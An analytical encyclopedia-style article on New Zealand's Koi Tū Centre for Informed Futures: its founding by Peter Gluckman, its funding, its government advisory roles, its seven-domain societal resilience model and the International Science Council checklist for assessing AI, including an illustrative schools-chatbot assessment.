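# Koi Tū Centre for Informed Futures on AI and societal resilience

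## Koi Tū's origins, funding and links to government

Koi Tū Centre for Informed Futures is a think tank in Auckland, New Zealand. It works on complex, slow-moving public problems, including falling trust in institutions, youth mental health, national risk and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work falls under societal resilience, a society's collective capacity to absorb, recover from and adapt to sudden shocks and long-term stresses. Sir Peter Gluckman, a paediatrician and biomedical scientist, set up Koi Tū in 2019 after nine years as chief science adviser to the prime minister. He has since also chaired two government advisory groups and led an international science body, so any estimate of Koi Tū's influence must separate it from his influence in these other roles.

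### From the prime minister's office to a charity

Gluckman was the first person to hold the adviser's post, from 2009 to 2018, and he served prime ministers from both main parties. He founded Koi Tū partly because he saw a "relative dearth of long-term thinking" in New Zealand policy, as he wrote in 2020 in *Koi Tū tackles long-term national and global issues*. He argued there that the right solutions had to reach past party politics and the electoral cycle. His other reason was misinformation. The University of Auckland's *Sir Peter Gluckman leads think tank focused on critical global issues* gave the centre's fundamental goal as countering misinformation and declining public trust with research and evidence-based advice.

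Gluckman and his team from the science advisory office started Koi Tū in 2019, by the centre's own account. The Governor-General of New Zealand, then Dame Patsy Reddy, hosted the public launch on 4 March 2020, which is probably why Koi Tū's staff page gives 2020 as the founding year. The University of Auckland housed the centre in its Faculty of Arts until 1 April 2025, according to a university letter that Webb (2025) obtained through *Science Advisory Group cost*, a request under New Zealand's official information law. Koi Tū is now a registered charity, and older descriptions of it as a university centre are out of date. Gluckman is still a professor at the university.

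Gluckman was also President of the International Science Council (ISC) from October 2021 (International Science Council, 2021) to October 2026, so Koi Tū's papers of December 2025 correctly gave him that title. The ISC is a non-governmental body in Paris with more than 250 members, which are scientific unions, national academies and research councils (International Science Council, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). It published the checklist for judging AI that Gluckman drafted with Hema Sridhar, now Koi Tū's deputy director. Linthorst (2026), in *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap*, reported that the Dutch physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf succeeded Gluckman at the ISC's congress in Beijing in late October 2026. The International Science Council (2026) also lists Dijkgraaf as President on the board that continues to 2028.

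### Money and people

Koi Tū relies mainly on philanthropy for money, but also takes contracts from government, industry and trusts if they do not compromise its independence. Its public list of supporters has thirteen names, without amounts. Nearly all are individuals, families and charitable foundations, including the Gluckman family. Andrew and Elle Grant are listed first, and an Andrew Grant who is a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey sits on Koi Tū's board.

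Koi Tū lists about fifteen staff, fellows and associates. Gluckman is the managing trustee, and Bridget Coates, a former director of the Reserve Bank, is the chair. Sridhar leads the work on technology, foresight and relations with government, after nearly twenty years in government, mostly in defence and national security. Felicia Low, who runs a programme on maternal and child health, has worked with Gluckman since 2008. Mark Evans leads a project on public trust in the police and has been a senior member of the police for fifteen years.

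Nothing in this record links Koi Tū to a political party, and Gluckman's service under governments led by both major parties supports its claim to be non-partisan. Its independence is harder to check. Without funding amounts, a reader cannot tell whether one or two donors provide most of the budget. Many of the staff come from the institutions that Koi Tū studies and advises, which gives it inside knowledge but makes it less detached from them. Gluckman is the founder, managing trustee, a frequent author and, through his family, a donor, so Koi Tū's positions are hard to distinguish from his own.

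### The method, and the case for consensus

Koi Tū calls itself a boundary organisation. It works between researchers and policymakers, combines evidence from several disciplines, and brings academics, officials and business people together for discussion. Its work repeatedly uses systems thinking and foresight. Systems thinking means analysing a problem through the interactions among its parts instead of one part at a time. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, without trying to predict which future will happen.

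*Systems thinking, foresight and wicked problems* (Sridhar, Low and Gluckman, 2025) gives the fullest account of both. A "wicked problem", a term the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973, has many interlocking causes and no single or final solution, and people disagree about what the problem is. A "tame" problem, such as where to build a bridge, has a clear statement and an end point. Housing is a wicked problem. More supply may help, but prices also depend on transport, planning rules, school zones, investment habits and an ageing population, and a policy aimed at one of these affects the others.

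To apply the method to youth crime, analysts, community leaders and officials would first map what pushes young people towards offending (family circumstances, drugs, gangs, social media) and what protects them. They would then model how several interventions might work together, since a mentoring scheme may do more for a child whose family is also getting help. Because a fall in offending takes years to appear, they would choose early indicators such as school attendance, pilot the programme, and have someone outside the responsible agency evaluate it. Sridhar and colleagues use driver education in the United States to show what can go wrong without such a map. When schools cut the courses to save money, deaths and injuries among young people fell, apparently because the courses had encouraged teenagers to start driving earlier.

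The political argument is that such problems need many actions across several ministries, and the benefits arrive long after New Zealand's three-year parliamentary term. A new government can undo its predecessor's work before anyone knows whether it succeeded. In *Wicked problems, policy and politics*, a commentary from the same month, Gluckman (2025) gives the example of energy, where policy has gone back and forth on a hydroelectric storage scheme at Lake Onslow and on offshore oil and gas exploration. He wants parties to start from the same evidence, agree on what the problem is, and then, if possible, agree on a long-term course. His model is Finland, where parties have agreed on how to manage public spending over the next decade and broadly support raising research investment. He attributes this to the country's habit of doing foresight in public.

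If people disagree about how to define a wicked problem because their values differ, politics may be unable to supply the "common agreement on the problem" that Sridhar and colleagues treat as the first step. Parties fight elections in large part over questions such as whether offshore gas is mainly a matter of energy security or of emissions. If the parties settle that question beforehand, voters can't decide it at the election, and they have no major party to turn to if the settlement proves wrong. Gluckman warns that polarised politics can produce stasis, but consensus can too, because requiring every large party to agree gives each one a veto.

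Both papers partly anticipate this objection. Sridhar and colleagues write that New Zealand is "a democracy, not a technocracy" and that ideological contest is essential to its health. Gluckman's fallback is that if the parties cannot agree, voters at least go to the polls better informed. The objection has little force against this weaker proposal of shared public analysis with the choice left open, but much more against a commitment by rival parties to the same programme over several terms. The papers alternate between the two proposals without settling on either.

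The evidence for the approach is also weaker than the papers' confident prose suggests. They cite Finland, Singapore and Denmark as examples, but neither paper tests whether foresight or consensus caused those countries' results. A chart in the paper by Sridhar and colleagues shows New Zealand's output per hour falling steadily behind that of other countries, including Australia. Australia also has three-year parliaments, so a short electoral cycle cannot be the whole explanation. By the authors' account, New Zealand's own trials have gone badly. Ministries gave low priority to the long-term briefings that a 2020 law required of them, and the results were "neither long-term nor provocative". A "social investment" scheme of 2015–2018 used linked government data to direct spending, but it still produced mostly single-year, single-action budget bids and never won public acceptance. The authors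 blame weak execution and short-term politics, though a sceptic could answer that any such method has to work despite short-term politics.

### Two advisory groups

In March 2024 the government put Gluckman in charge of two reviews. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) convened the Science System Advisory Group, and the Ministry of Education convened the University Advisory Group. MBIE's *Science System Advisory Group* page attributes the shared chair to the close ties between universities and research, and states that Koi Tū supplied the science group's secretariat.

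*Procurement Plan for the Science System Advisory Group Secretariat Function* (Wolkenhauer and Blaschke, 2024) estimated that the secretariat contract would cost NZ$480,202, roughly double the ministry's first budget, partly because officials had added services such as a website. MBIE chose Koi Tū without competing quotes, on the grounds that the ministry lacked staff of its own and Koi Tū had the skills the advisory group's chair needed. The two officials noted that the chair was also Koi Tū's director, and they relied on the wider University of Auckland to monitor the conflict of interest. Koi Tū left the university on 1 April 2025, while the group was still taking submissions for its second report.

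The headline sum overstates what Koi Tū earned. The accounts that MBIE (2025) released, which run to 29 October 2024, list a grant of $485,004 and itemised costs totalling about $274,000. The printed "grand total" of $210,996 is the difference between the two, so it appears to be unspent money, not the cost. Members' fees made up $99,108 of the spending, and salaries about $52,000. According to the letter to Webb, Gluckman's fees as chair had reached $79,200 by March 2025, equivalent to 88 days at $900 a day. For the university group, education officials offered to do most of the secretariat work and agreed with Gluckman on a Koi Tū contract of less than $50,000.

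Ministers announced their first science decisions in January 2025. In RNZ's *Advisory group pleased as Crown Research Institutes to merge* (2025), Gluckman said he saw "very strong alignment" with his group's advice. The New Zealand Association of Scientists disagreed in a statement published by Scoop as *Science System Advisory Group Report Receives Only Selective Engagement From Government*. The association accused ministers of picking out restructures and commercial incentives from a report in which Gluckman's group had warned against treating its recommendations as a "smorgasbord".

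Later decisions partly support both views. The group's second report, *Science System Advisory Group Report* (Gluckman, Ahie and colleagues, 2025), made 28 recommendations, and RNZ's *Science review doubles down on 'particularly fragile', underfunded system* (2025) covered the response. RNZ's *University advisory group calls for tougher entry requirements* (2025) reported which recommendations on universities the minister, Shane Reti, accepted and rejected.

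| What the groups proposed | What ministers did |
|---|---|
| Reform the seven state research institutes, sorting their work by function | Merged the seven into three; Gluckman and colleagues warned that a plain merger would preserve the old duplication |
| Put universities, research and innovation under one ministry | Gave them one minister but kept separate agencies |
| Merge the main research funds into one national council | Created Research Funding New Zealand, agreed in principle to add health research, and left out the international Catalyst Fund (RNZ) |
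| Spend more public money on research | Kept the funding pool the same size (RNZ) |
| Create a separate council to fund and oversee universities | Refused, citing cost and complexity, and set up a strategy group under the minister (RNZ) |
| End the six-yearly assessment of academics' research | Agreed, and turned to measures such as citations (RNZ) |
| Consider tougher university entry standards | Refused (RNZ) |

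The government accepted much of the structural advice but little of the advice that cost money or moved power away from ministers. The university council had been the highest priority of the group that recommended it. The strategy group that replaced it has no governance powers and works through discussion instead of formal recommendations. Gluckman and colleagues estimated the Crown's research spending at 0.57% of GDP, compared with the 1% that many advanced economies aim for, and called the research system fragile after decades of underfunding.

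Reports differ on how many of the university recommendations the cabinet accepted. Times Higher Education's *NZ university review ‘moved the dial’, says chair Gluckman* (2025) reported that, of 63 recommendations, the cabinet accepted 36 fully or in part, mostly or wholly opposed 17 and deferred 10. Newstalk ZB's *Advisory group calls for university entrance requirements to be changed* (2025) reported only 23 acceptances, probably because it counted partial agreement differently. Gluckman told Times Higher Education that the cabinet had instructed his group to be provocative, and that "transactional politics" always modifies such advice.

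Koi Tū had very little authority over the reviews, which ministers commissioned, and the nine members of the science group put their names to its reports. Koi Tū ran the secretariat, which helped with analysis and drafting, and Sridhar was project lead. It is also uncertain whether the merger was the group's own idea. Correspondence released by MBIE includes a ministry paper on "consolidating" the research institutes, which officials sent to the group in April 2024, three months before its first report. In May an email passed on two of Gluckman's older papers as "highly relevant", so some of the thinking came from his earlier career. Koi Tū's *Government releases University Advisory Group reports* nonetheless introduces him first as Koi Tū's director and then as the group's chair.

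Both roles have produced calls for oversight of the government's use of AI and linked personal data. In April 2025 the science group recommended distinct oversight to win public confidence. That December, Sridhar and colleagues called for a "truly independent oversight mechanism", this time under Koi Tū's name alone, and in September 2026 Koi Tū proposed a statutory body to provide it.

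## Societal resilience, disinformation and national risk

Koi Tū supports oversight of the government's use of AI partly because it expects oversight to build trust. Gluckman and Sridhar (2025), in *Social cohesion*, argue that independent checks on public-sector data and AI "would be trust enhancing", and that a democracy with too little trust copes badly with crises. They want to protect social cohesion, the trust and cooperation among people, and between people and institutions, that let a society act together. Koi Tū put cohesion at the centre of its work in 2019, and by 2026 it was treating cohesion as one part of societal resilience.

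### From cohesion to resilience

In April 2020, during New Zealand's first Covid-19 lockdown, Bardsley's *Societal resilience* set out Koi Tū's early definition of resilience as the ability of a society or an organisation to adapt or "transform positively" in response to major transitions or threats. Bardsley called cohesion a "critical precursor" to resilience and defined it as a willingness to cooperate among people who accept their diversity. Cohesion, in this account, depends on belonging, inclusion, participation, recognition and legitimacy. Bardsley also announced an international project to collect experts' views on what strengthens or undermines resilience and then map how those factors affect one another.

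*Societal resilience and cohesion* (Bardsley, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported on that project for a worldwide network of government science advisers. *Sustaining Aotearoa New Zealand as a cohesive society* (Gluckman, Bardsley and colleagues, December 2021) focused on New Zealand. *Addressing the challenges to social cohesion*, published before the 2023 election, described growing polarisation and attributed this partly to people who spread misinformation (false claims) and disinformation (false claims meant to deceive), according to the release that Scoop published. Its proposed remedies included an accord among the political parties to improve parliamentary debate and a more precautionary approach to technologies such as AI.

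Covid-19 shaped much of this work. Gluckman and Sridhar write that people pull together at the start of a crisis and then divide into those who can put it behind them and those who cannot. They see the same pattern after the Christchurch earthquakes and the Auckland floods, and they want disaster inquiries to address the repair of trust as well as of roads and buildings. In March 2026 the Royal Commission on the Covid-19 response recommended that a government agency support research on trust and cohesion and turn it into policy advice. In *It's time to talk about societal resilience*, Higgins, Lala and Gluckman welcomed this but wanted the agency to take a broader view. They complained that officials had found it convenient to treat cohesion as a matter of extremism.

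Three months later, in *Societal resilience*, Higgins and Lala (2026) made cohesion part of a wider model. They argued that trust between neighbours does not by itself give a country the capacity to handle a broken supply chain or a geopolitical shock, and that a policy focused only on cohesion can end up placing the burden of resilience on individuals while the systems around them fail.

Koi Tū followed this on 17 September 2026 with a report on reframing cohesion and resilience. According to Koi Tū's *News*, the report argues that cohesion is a strategic national asset as well as a social good, and is essential to resilience, prosperity and security. Most of that was already in the 2025 commentary, where Gluckman and Sridhar called social capital a national asset and argued that prosperity and stability depend on cohesion. The emphasis on security is new and timely. In the same month, the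 New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF, 2026) described work with officials, academics and industry on what the country could learn from Sweden's "Total Defence" model, with disinformation and natural disasters among the threats.

Security language may win the attention of ministers who would ignore a paper on belonging. It also risks reviving the narrow view that Higgins and colleagues criticised, in which the state is interested in cohesion mainly where it suspects a threat. Britain's Prevent programme against radicalisation is a warning, because it tried to build trust and carry out surveillance in the same communities.

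### The seven domains

Higgins and Lala apply the idea of societal resilience to slow stressors, such as rising inequality, as well as to sudden shocks, such as a pandemic. Recovery need not mean returning to how things were, since a society may do better to change. In their model, resilience comes from the interaction of seven domains, adapted from a 2025 article by Christer Pursiainen. Their main addition was the information environment, meaning the media, platforms and habits through which people get, judge and share information.

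| Domain | What Higgins and Lala include |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Climate, biodiversity, land, water and natural resources |
| Economic | Jobs and incomes, trade, infrastructure, productivity and a stable financial system |
| Technological | AI and other digital systems, innovation, and technologies the country depends on |
| Institutional | How well the country is governed, its public services, and trust in institutions |
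| Social | Communities, relationships and trust between people |
| Information environment | The soundness of information systems and how people engage with them |
| Geopolitical | International relations, security, supply chains and global stability |

Cohesion covers only the social and institutional domains. AI is one item in the technological domain, although several of the harms that worry Koi Tū would appear elsewhere, above all in the information environment. The model accounts for this through the interactions between domains, so AI's effects on the other six domains matter more than its place in the table.

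An invented example shows how a disruption might spread from one area to another. A cyclone floods a rural district (environmental). Someone uses an AI tool (technological) to make a video in which a civil defence official announces that a dam is about to fail. The video spreads through community Facebook groups (information environment), and because the local newspaper has closed, no reporter rings the dam's operator to check. Families leave safe houses and drive into floodwater. A second fake video shows migrants looting, and neighbours turn on one another (social). Officials deny both stories, but some residents now doubt every official message and ignore a genuine evacuation order the next night (institutional). Queues of cars block the road that fuel and food trucks need (economic). If investigators trace the videos to a foreign state, ministers must manage a diplomatic dispute while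 still asking other countries for help (geopolitical).

The early steps resemble what happened after the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, when AI-generated content spread quickly online and added to the uncertainty. Lala described this in a February 2026 article, which Koi Tū's *Social cohesion & resilience* summarises.

Several things could break such a chain, including a local radio station, an alert system that people already trust, and neighbours who know each other. Labels on AI-made video would act on only one link. An official can use the model to list these points of intervention and see that a newspaper closure might be a matter for emergency planners. The model doesn't show which point most deserves funding, because Higgins and Lala don't say how strong each link is.

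### Disinformation, news media and platforms

Gluckman and Sridhar divide trust into two kinds. Social trust exists between groups with different values, and institutional trust exists between people and the bodies that shape their lives, including the police, courts, banks, hospitals, universities and the media. They say changes in the information environment damage both.

Platforms compete for attention to sell advertising, and extreme or identity-based content holds attention well, so their algorithms show people more of it. Centrist politicians look bland by comparison. News companies that have lost their advertising to the platforms turn to opinion and sensation to win clicks. Anonymity and weakened libel law let abuse go unpunished. People who see different material then stop sharing a common set of facts, and become quicker to think badly of other groups and of institutions. Trust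 makes people less susceptible to misinformation, so as they lose trust, they also become more likely to believe further false claims.

Gluckman and Sridhar say AI adds to this in two ways. It produces more of the targeted content, and chatbots increasingly choose what information each person sees, which creates personalised "truths" and takes readers away from the news outlets that once gave people shared facts. The second effect could not yet have been large in New Zealand in late 2025, when only 5% of respondents to a Helen Clark Foundation survey named AI tools as a news source.

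Gluckman and Sridhar's clearest remedy concerns local news. They treat "news deserts" as a threat to local democracy because community outlets replace rumour with checked facts, report events that larger outlets ignore, and give people a reason to take part in local life. They explain the problems with platforms much better than they explain how to fix them. They object that neither the people who post harmful content nor the companies that host it face much accountability, and they want AI to be transparent and accountable. But the commentary doesn't propose a specific subsidy for journalism or a specific legal duty for platforms.

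Gluckman and Sridhar also need more support for their causal claim. To show that people evolved to detect trustworthiness, they cite *Not Born Yesterday* by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, whose main argument is that people are much harder to fool than most commentators assume. If Mercier is right, false stories may mostly reach people who already distrust institutions, and disinformation would then be more a symptom of low cohesion than a cause of it. Gluckman and Sridhar list many other causes but do not try to rank them: inequality, broken economic promises, loss of status, weak rules on lobbying, the overuse of parliamentary urgency, and some arrogance among scientists.

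### The test of a national survey

The best New Zealand evidence on that ranking comes from *Social Cohesion in New Zealand 2026* (2026) by the Helen Clark Foundation, a think tank named after a former Labour prime minister. An appendix to its earlier report, *Social Cohesion in New Zealand* (2025), sets out Koi Tū's framework of factors that affect cohesion.

A polling company, Talbot Mills Research, surveyed 2,882 adults for the foundation in November and December 2025. It recruited extra Māori, Pacific and Asian respondents and weighted the results to match the population. Most questions repeated those put to 2,631 people a year earlier, which were based on a long-running Australian survey. The foundation converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged them into an index. Scores fell in all five parts of the index: belonging, worth, social inclusion and justice, participation,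 and acceptance of others.

| Share of respondents who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feel they belong in New Zealand | 82% | 84% |
| Agree that hard work brings a better life | 51% | 45% |
| Agree that everyone has a fair chance at the jobs they seek | 39% | 31% |
| Trust the government to do the right thing most of the time | 42% | 39% |
| Think courts decide fairly all or most of the time | 57% | 45% |
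| Are satisfied with their own finances | 32% | 34% |

Attachment to the country held up while belief in its fairness dropped. The foundation gives two incompatible figures for the share who think elections are fair, 80% and 51%, so neither is reliable. A clustering algorithm run on both years of data sorted people into three groups: 30% connected, 41% ambivalent and 28% alienated. The alienated group included almost half of Māori and Pasifika respondents, nearly half of Green voters and seven in ten voters for the populist New Zealand First party.

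How people felt about their finances was the best predictor of their cohesion score, better than whether they owned a home or had gone without meals. Compared with people who called themselves prosperous, those "just getting along" scored 6.5 points lower, those struggling to pay bills 9 points lower, and those who called themselves poor 14.4 points lower. Being religious added 4.6 points and being female added one.

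The foundation found no clear causal link for social media. Users looked worse off in the raw figures, but they were also younger and poorer, which could explain the difference. Some heavy users scored well on many measures. People who got their news from a wide variety of media tended to do better, and those who avoided all media also avoided civic life. Users of X and Reddit had notably low trust in institutions, though the data can't show whether the platforms lowered it or attracted people who already had little. Isolated people were more likely to post political views online (32% against 22%) and less likely to vote (75% against 85%), which would be consistent with isolation leading to angry posting.

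This seems to count against an account centred on disinformation. The Helen Clark Foundation's *Social cohesion in New Zealand in 2026* (2026) went further, calling financial stress the "single biggest driver" when publicising the results, but the survey does not establish that. It shows that poorer people report less cohesion than richer people in the same year, which does not explain why the national score fell between two years. Satisfaction with personal finances rose slightly over that period, so worsening personal finances are unlikely to explain the fall. The foundation concedes that the direction of cause is uncertain, since people who withdraw from society may become poorer. The answers are also self-reported, so a pessimistic respondent may rate both their own finances and the courts lower.

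Koi Tū could also reply that its theory is about a shared environment. If platforms have coarsened politics and journalism for everyone, people who never open Facebook are affected too, and a comparison of heavy and light users would miss most of the damage. That is a fair defence, but it still means the survey doesn't support the theory. Support would have to come from other evidence, such as a comparison of towns that lost their newspaper with similar towns that kept one. The public leans towards Koi Tū's view, as some 54% of respondents thought social media was bad for society and 28% thought it was good.

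The foundation's longer series partly fits Koi Tū's account of Covid-19. Trust in government peaked in 2020 and has fallen since, which broadly matches the early unity and later division that Gluckman and Sridhar describe. They also hold that trust in institutions was falling well before the pandemic, but the series, which is still short, shows no such decline in trust in the New Zealand government.

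The survey mostly changes the order of policy priorities. The foundation puts relief of financial stress first, followed by secure housing and places where people from different backgrounds meet regularly. Koi Tū's proposals on local news are compatible with these measures but look like a weak substitute for them. Gluckman and Sridhar, who write at length about perceived unfairness, would probably not present the proposals as a replacement.

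### A national risk assessment authority

Koi Tū's most concrete proposal on resilience is a national risk assessment authority. The idea grew out of a 2021 report, *Uncertain but inevitable*, in which Gluckman and Bardsley argued that New Zealand repeatedly fails to prepare for foreseeable high-impact events. RNZ's *Governments must not just identify risks but prepare to deal with them* (2021) covered the report's call for more political transparency. Gluckman and Bardsley called for the authority in *Risk listening* in 2023, weeks after Cyclone Gabrielle had devastated parts of the North Island.

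"Risk listening" is Koi Tū's term for the ability of policymakers and the public to take in a risk assessment and act on it. Scientists may describe a flood risk accurately for years while councils go on approving houses on the flood plain. Better science won't fix that, because the failure lies in bias, incentives and communication. Koi Tū's *National risk assessment authority needed to better prepare for risk* sets out what the authors wanted:

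- an independent unit that assesses national risks and reports to Parliament, not to ministers
- a national risk register, open to the public and maintained independently of politicians
- early warning systems that cover several hazards at once, with better data on risk and on who is most vulnerable
- scenarios for complex and compounding risks, drawn up with a wide range of experts

The announcement's main examples of catastrophic risks are the storms and floods of early 2023. It treats climate change, widening inequity and the loss of cohesion as stresses that make any hazard worse. It has no fixed list of catastrophic risks, and AI is not among its examples.

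The government has kept this work within the executive, where the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) houses a National Risk and Resilience Directorate. DPMC's draft briefing *Building New Zealand’s Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025) refers to a national framework that identifies the most significant potential crises, and warns that delaying investment in resilience costs far more in the long run. Officials now share much of Koi Tū's diagnosis, but the risk function still answers to the prime minister. This agreement is weak evidence of Koi Tū's influence, because other researchers were pressing the same point. The Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) published a response that praised the briefing's move from reaction to prevention but argued that it must "squarely confront global catastrophic risks". Koi Tū's influence on these researchers is clearer, since another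 PHCC article uses the 2021 report as its account of how official thinking on risk has developed since 2014.

Independence would help because officials who work for the prime minister have reasons to play down a risk that the government has decided not to spend money on. A public register would make that harder. Gluckman accepted that ministers may overrule the experts, provided they explain why. He also said that neither risk assessment nor the response to it should be politicised. This is hard to accept for the response, because although hydrologists can be left to judge how likely a flood is, whether to buy out the houses in its path, and with whose money, is a political decision.

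Reporting to Parliament may also achieve less than Koi Tū hopes. New Zealand's Auditor-General and Ombudsman already report to Parliament, and Gluckman and Sridhar complain that governments of both sides have been "somewhat dismissive" of their advice. A risk authority with no power to demand a reply could expect similar treatment. A law requiring ministers to answer its findings by a set date would address this problem more directly than independence alone.

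### What the resilience model does not measure

Higgins and Lala acknowledge that New Zealand has no national framework for assessing resilience across the seven domains, and they call for one that is "structured, measurable and integrated". Their paper offers no indicators for any domain and no measured results. They also say Koi Tū is well placed to lead the work, which makes the paper partly a bid for it. The gap is not new, as Bardsley had promised systems maps and country-specific analyses in 2020.

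Some of the measurement work is already done. The Ministry of Social Development publishes cohesion indicators that a royal commission recommended after the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks, and has updated them with data to September 2024. The Helen Clark Foundation now has two years of comparable surveys. Higgins and Lala's reading list includes a New Zealand resilience index and the European Commission's resilience dashboards. None of these sources provides evidence for the distinctive claim in Higgins and Lala's model, that the interactions between domains matter as well as the strength of each.

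Researchers could test that claim by scoring districts on each domain before the next major storm, predicting which would recover fastest, and checking whether a model with interactions between domains predicted better than a simple sum of the scores. They would have to define recovery in advance. Higgins and Lala want a "dynamic" definition of success, under which a society can succeed by returning to its old state or by changing into something new. This is a sensible way to describe history, but without a standard set beforehand, almost any outcome short of collapse could count as resilience.

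Higgins and Lala support the value of fast recovery with a 2026 study by D. Shaw and J. Scully for Britain's National Consortium for Societal Resilience, which found a social return on investment of 35:1, or £35 of estimated social value for each £1 spent. Shaw and Scully measured the capacity of communities to recover after a shock. Higgins and Lala say in a footnote that this is narrower than their own definition of resilience, which also includes trade, technology, foreign relations and slow-moving stressors such as inequality. The ratio may be a good argument for funding community recovery groups, but it is not an estimate of the return on a programme across all seven domains.

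## The International Science Council checklist for judging AI

Before Koi Tū published its resilience model, Gluckman and Sridhar examined AI in much more detail in a checklist they drafted for the ISC in 2023 and revised in 2024. It lists questions for governments, regulators and companies to work through before deciding whether to permit, restrict or adopt a technology.

Both versions credit Gluckman as ISC President and Sridhar as a University of Auckland researcher and former defence science adviser, without mentioning Koi Tū. Koi Tū's announcement, *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework*, introduces Gluckman as its director and Sridhar as its strategic adviser for technological futures. Koi Tū can fairly claim both authors as its own, but the checklist reached an international audience under the ISC's name.

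### From principles to a checklist

By 2023 UNESCO, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies) and others had published broad principles for AI. But an official can't decide whether a hospital should buy a particular diagnostic tool from a principle such as fairness alone. The International Science Council's *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023), the first version of the checklist, described an "ontological gap" between such principles and actual regulation, meaning that regulators had no agreed list of what to consider.

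In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, Gluckman recalled that about eighteen months earlier, leading scientists had asked whether the ISC would become the independent assessor of fast-moving AI technologies. He found the idea "superficially appealing", but after discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels, he and his colleagues judged it impractical. He did not say why. Money was probably part of the reason, because the ISC is funded mainly by its members' dues, and assessing AI systems would take specialist staff and access to companies' models. The ISC did not go straight to regulation either because, he argued, general rules are "almost meaningless" for a technology that changes so quickly when nobody has settled what to regulate or why.

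The October 2023 draft had 66 criteria, each with one or more sample questions. Gluckman and Sridhar proposed that the International Science Council (ISC) maintain the list and, if the response was good, form a diverse expert working group to develop it. The revised version, the ISC's *A guide for policy-makers* (2024), has 74 criteria but omits both proposals. It still describes the framework as "adaptive and evolving" but does not name anyone to revise it.

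The authors added ten criteria, several of which reflect feedback about harm to existing systems and bodies of knowledge. These cover Indigenous knowledge, the integrity of science, public acceptance, military uses of civilian technology, and the risk that countries will split into blocs with incompatible rules. The authors also removed two criteria, one on trade agreements and one, headed "equity", on whether a technology would reduce or increase economic, social, educational and geographical inequality. A narrower question about digital divides partly replaces the equity criterion. Removing it was odd, because the authors later listed inequality among the causes of lost trust.

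Some respondents wanted case studies showing how the framework would work in practice. The guide includes none, because they would be a large undertaking and might narrow people's idea of what the framework was for. It says policymakers should write them with experts who know the local setting. The guide reports "overwhelming" feedback in favour of such an analysis, but it quotes no critics.

New Zealand's ambassador to France hosted the launch in Paris, with Judith Collins, then the science and technology minister, as special guest. The International Science Council timed the release for a meeting of OECD science ministers that April and offered the framework as an editable spreadsheet (*Unlocking the Future*, 2024). Trade press coverage, such as iStart's *Kiwi researchers launch global emerging tech framework*, mostly summarised the contents. The guide claims independence from government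 and industry interests. The International Science Council's *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025) acknowledges support from New Zealand's MBIE, among other funders, in 2022–2024. This is not evidence of interference, but the guide would have been more convincing if it had disclosed who paid for the work.

### What the checklist covers

The web version of *A guide for policy-makers* marks the origin of each criterion. Some come from a 2018 report on digital wellbeing that Gluckman wrote with K. Allen for an international network of government science advisers. Others come from the OECD's 2022 system for classifying AI, and the rest are new.

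| Area | From the 2018 report | From the OECD | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Social life | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Civic life | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Economy and trade | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Environment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Geopolitics | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Data | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Model | 0 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Tasks and output | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **17** | **38** | **19** | **74** |

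The 2018 report supplied most of the questions about how people live together, including effects on friendships, teachers, news media, the rule of law and social cohesion. The OECD supplied nearly all the technical questions, such as who owns the data, how developers built the model, and how much a human supervises it. It also supplied questions about users' rights and whether a failure would disrupt essential services. The geopolitical and environmental criteria are all new, and range from surveillance and disinformation to whether technology companies now hold powers that once belonged to states.

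Gluckman's description of the approach as "highly novel" at the launch was generous, since three-quarters of the checklist's criteria come from two earlier documents. Combining them was the useful step, because an official using only the OECD system would learn a lot about a model but little about how it might affect a town's newspaper.

Many of the technical criteria describe a system without helping anyone judge it. For example, whether a model is "generative, discriminative or both" (whether it produces new content or sorts existing content) has no good or bad answer. According to a footnote, the technological criteria, which make up 27 of the 74, are specific to AI and would need revision for other fields. This undercuts the paper's claim that the framework is "immediately transferable" to quantum technology and synthetic biology.

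### An illustration: a chatbot for secondary schools

Suppose an education ministry is thinking of giving every secondary school pupil free access to a general-purpose chatbot. The case and the answers below are invented, but the questions are shortened versions of those in the 2024 guide.

| Criterion | Question | What officials might write |
|---|---|---|
| Users' AI competency | Do the likely users understand the system? | Many 13-year-olds won't know that a fluent answer can be false. Lessons should come first. |
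| Optionality | Can users opt out, or challenge the output? | Not in practice, if teachers set homework that requires it. |
| Human development | Does it affect how people acquire key skills? | Pupils may write fewer essays unaided, but weaker writers would get feedback more often. |
| Mental health | Could it worsen anxiety or loneliness, or relieve them? | Either. Some pupils will confide in it late at night, when no counsellor is available. |
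| Public education | Does it change teachers' roles or inequity among students? | It offers tutoring to families who can't pay for it, provided the pupil has a device at home. |
| Privacy | Do several parties share responsibility for personal data? | Yes: the school, the ministry and the company. The contract must say who answers for a leak. |
| Indigenous knowledge | Could the system corrupt or misuse it? | Possibly. Māori experts should check its answers on Māori history before the launch. |
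| Evaluation | Do methods exist for evaluating the output? | For exam questions, yes. For advice to a distressed pupil, much less so. |

The officials now have a list of issues and several jobs to do. If they had been thinking mainly about cheating and privacy, they might have missed the opt-out problem or the need for Māori advice. But the guide has no scores or weights for the answers and no threshold at which the ministry should refuse, so two officials could agree on every line of the table and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

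The 74 criteria also don't cover what would happen if the ministry did nothing. Many pupils would presumably use commercial chatbots at home anyway, so the choice may be between supervised and unsupervised use. An assessment that records only the risks of the official chatbot would then make rejecting it look safer than it is.

### The case for breadth, and the problem of trade-offs

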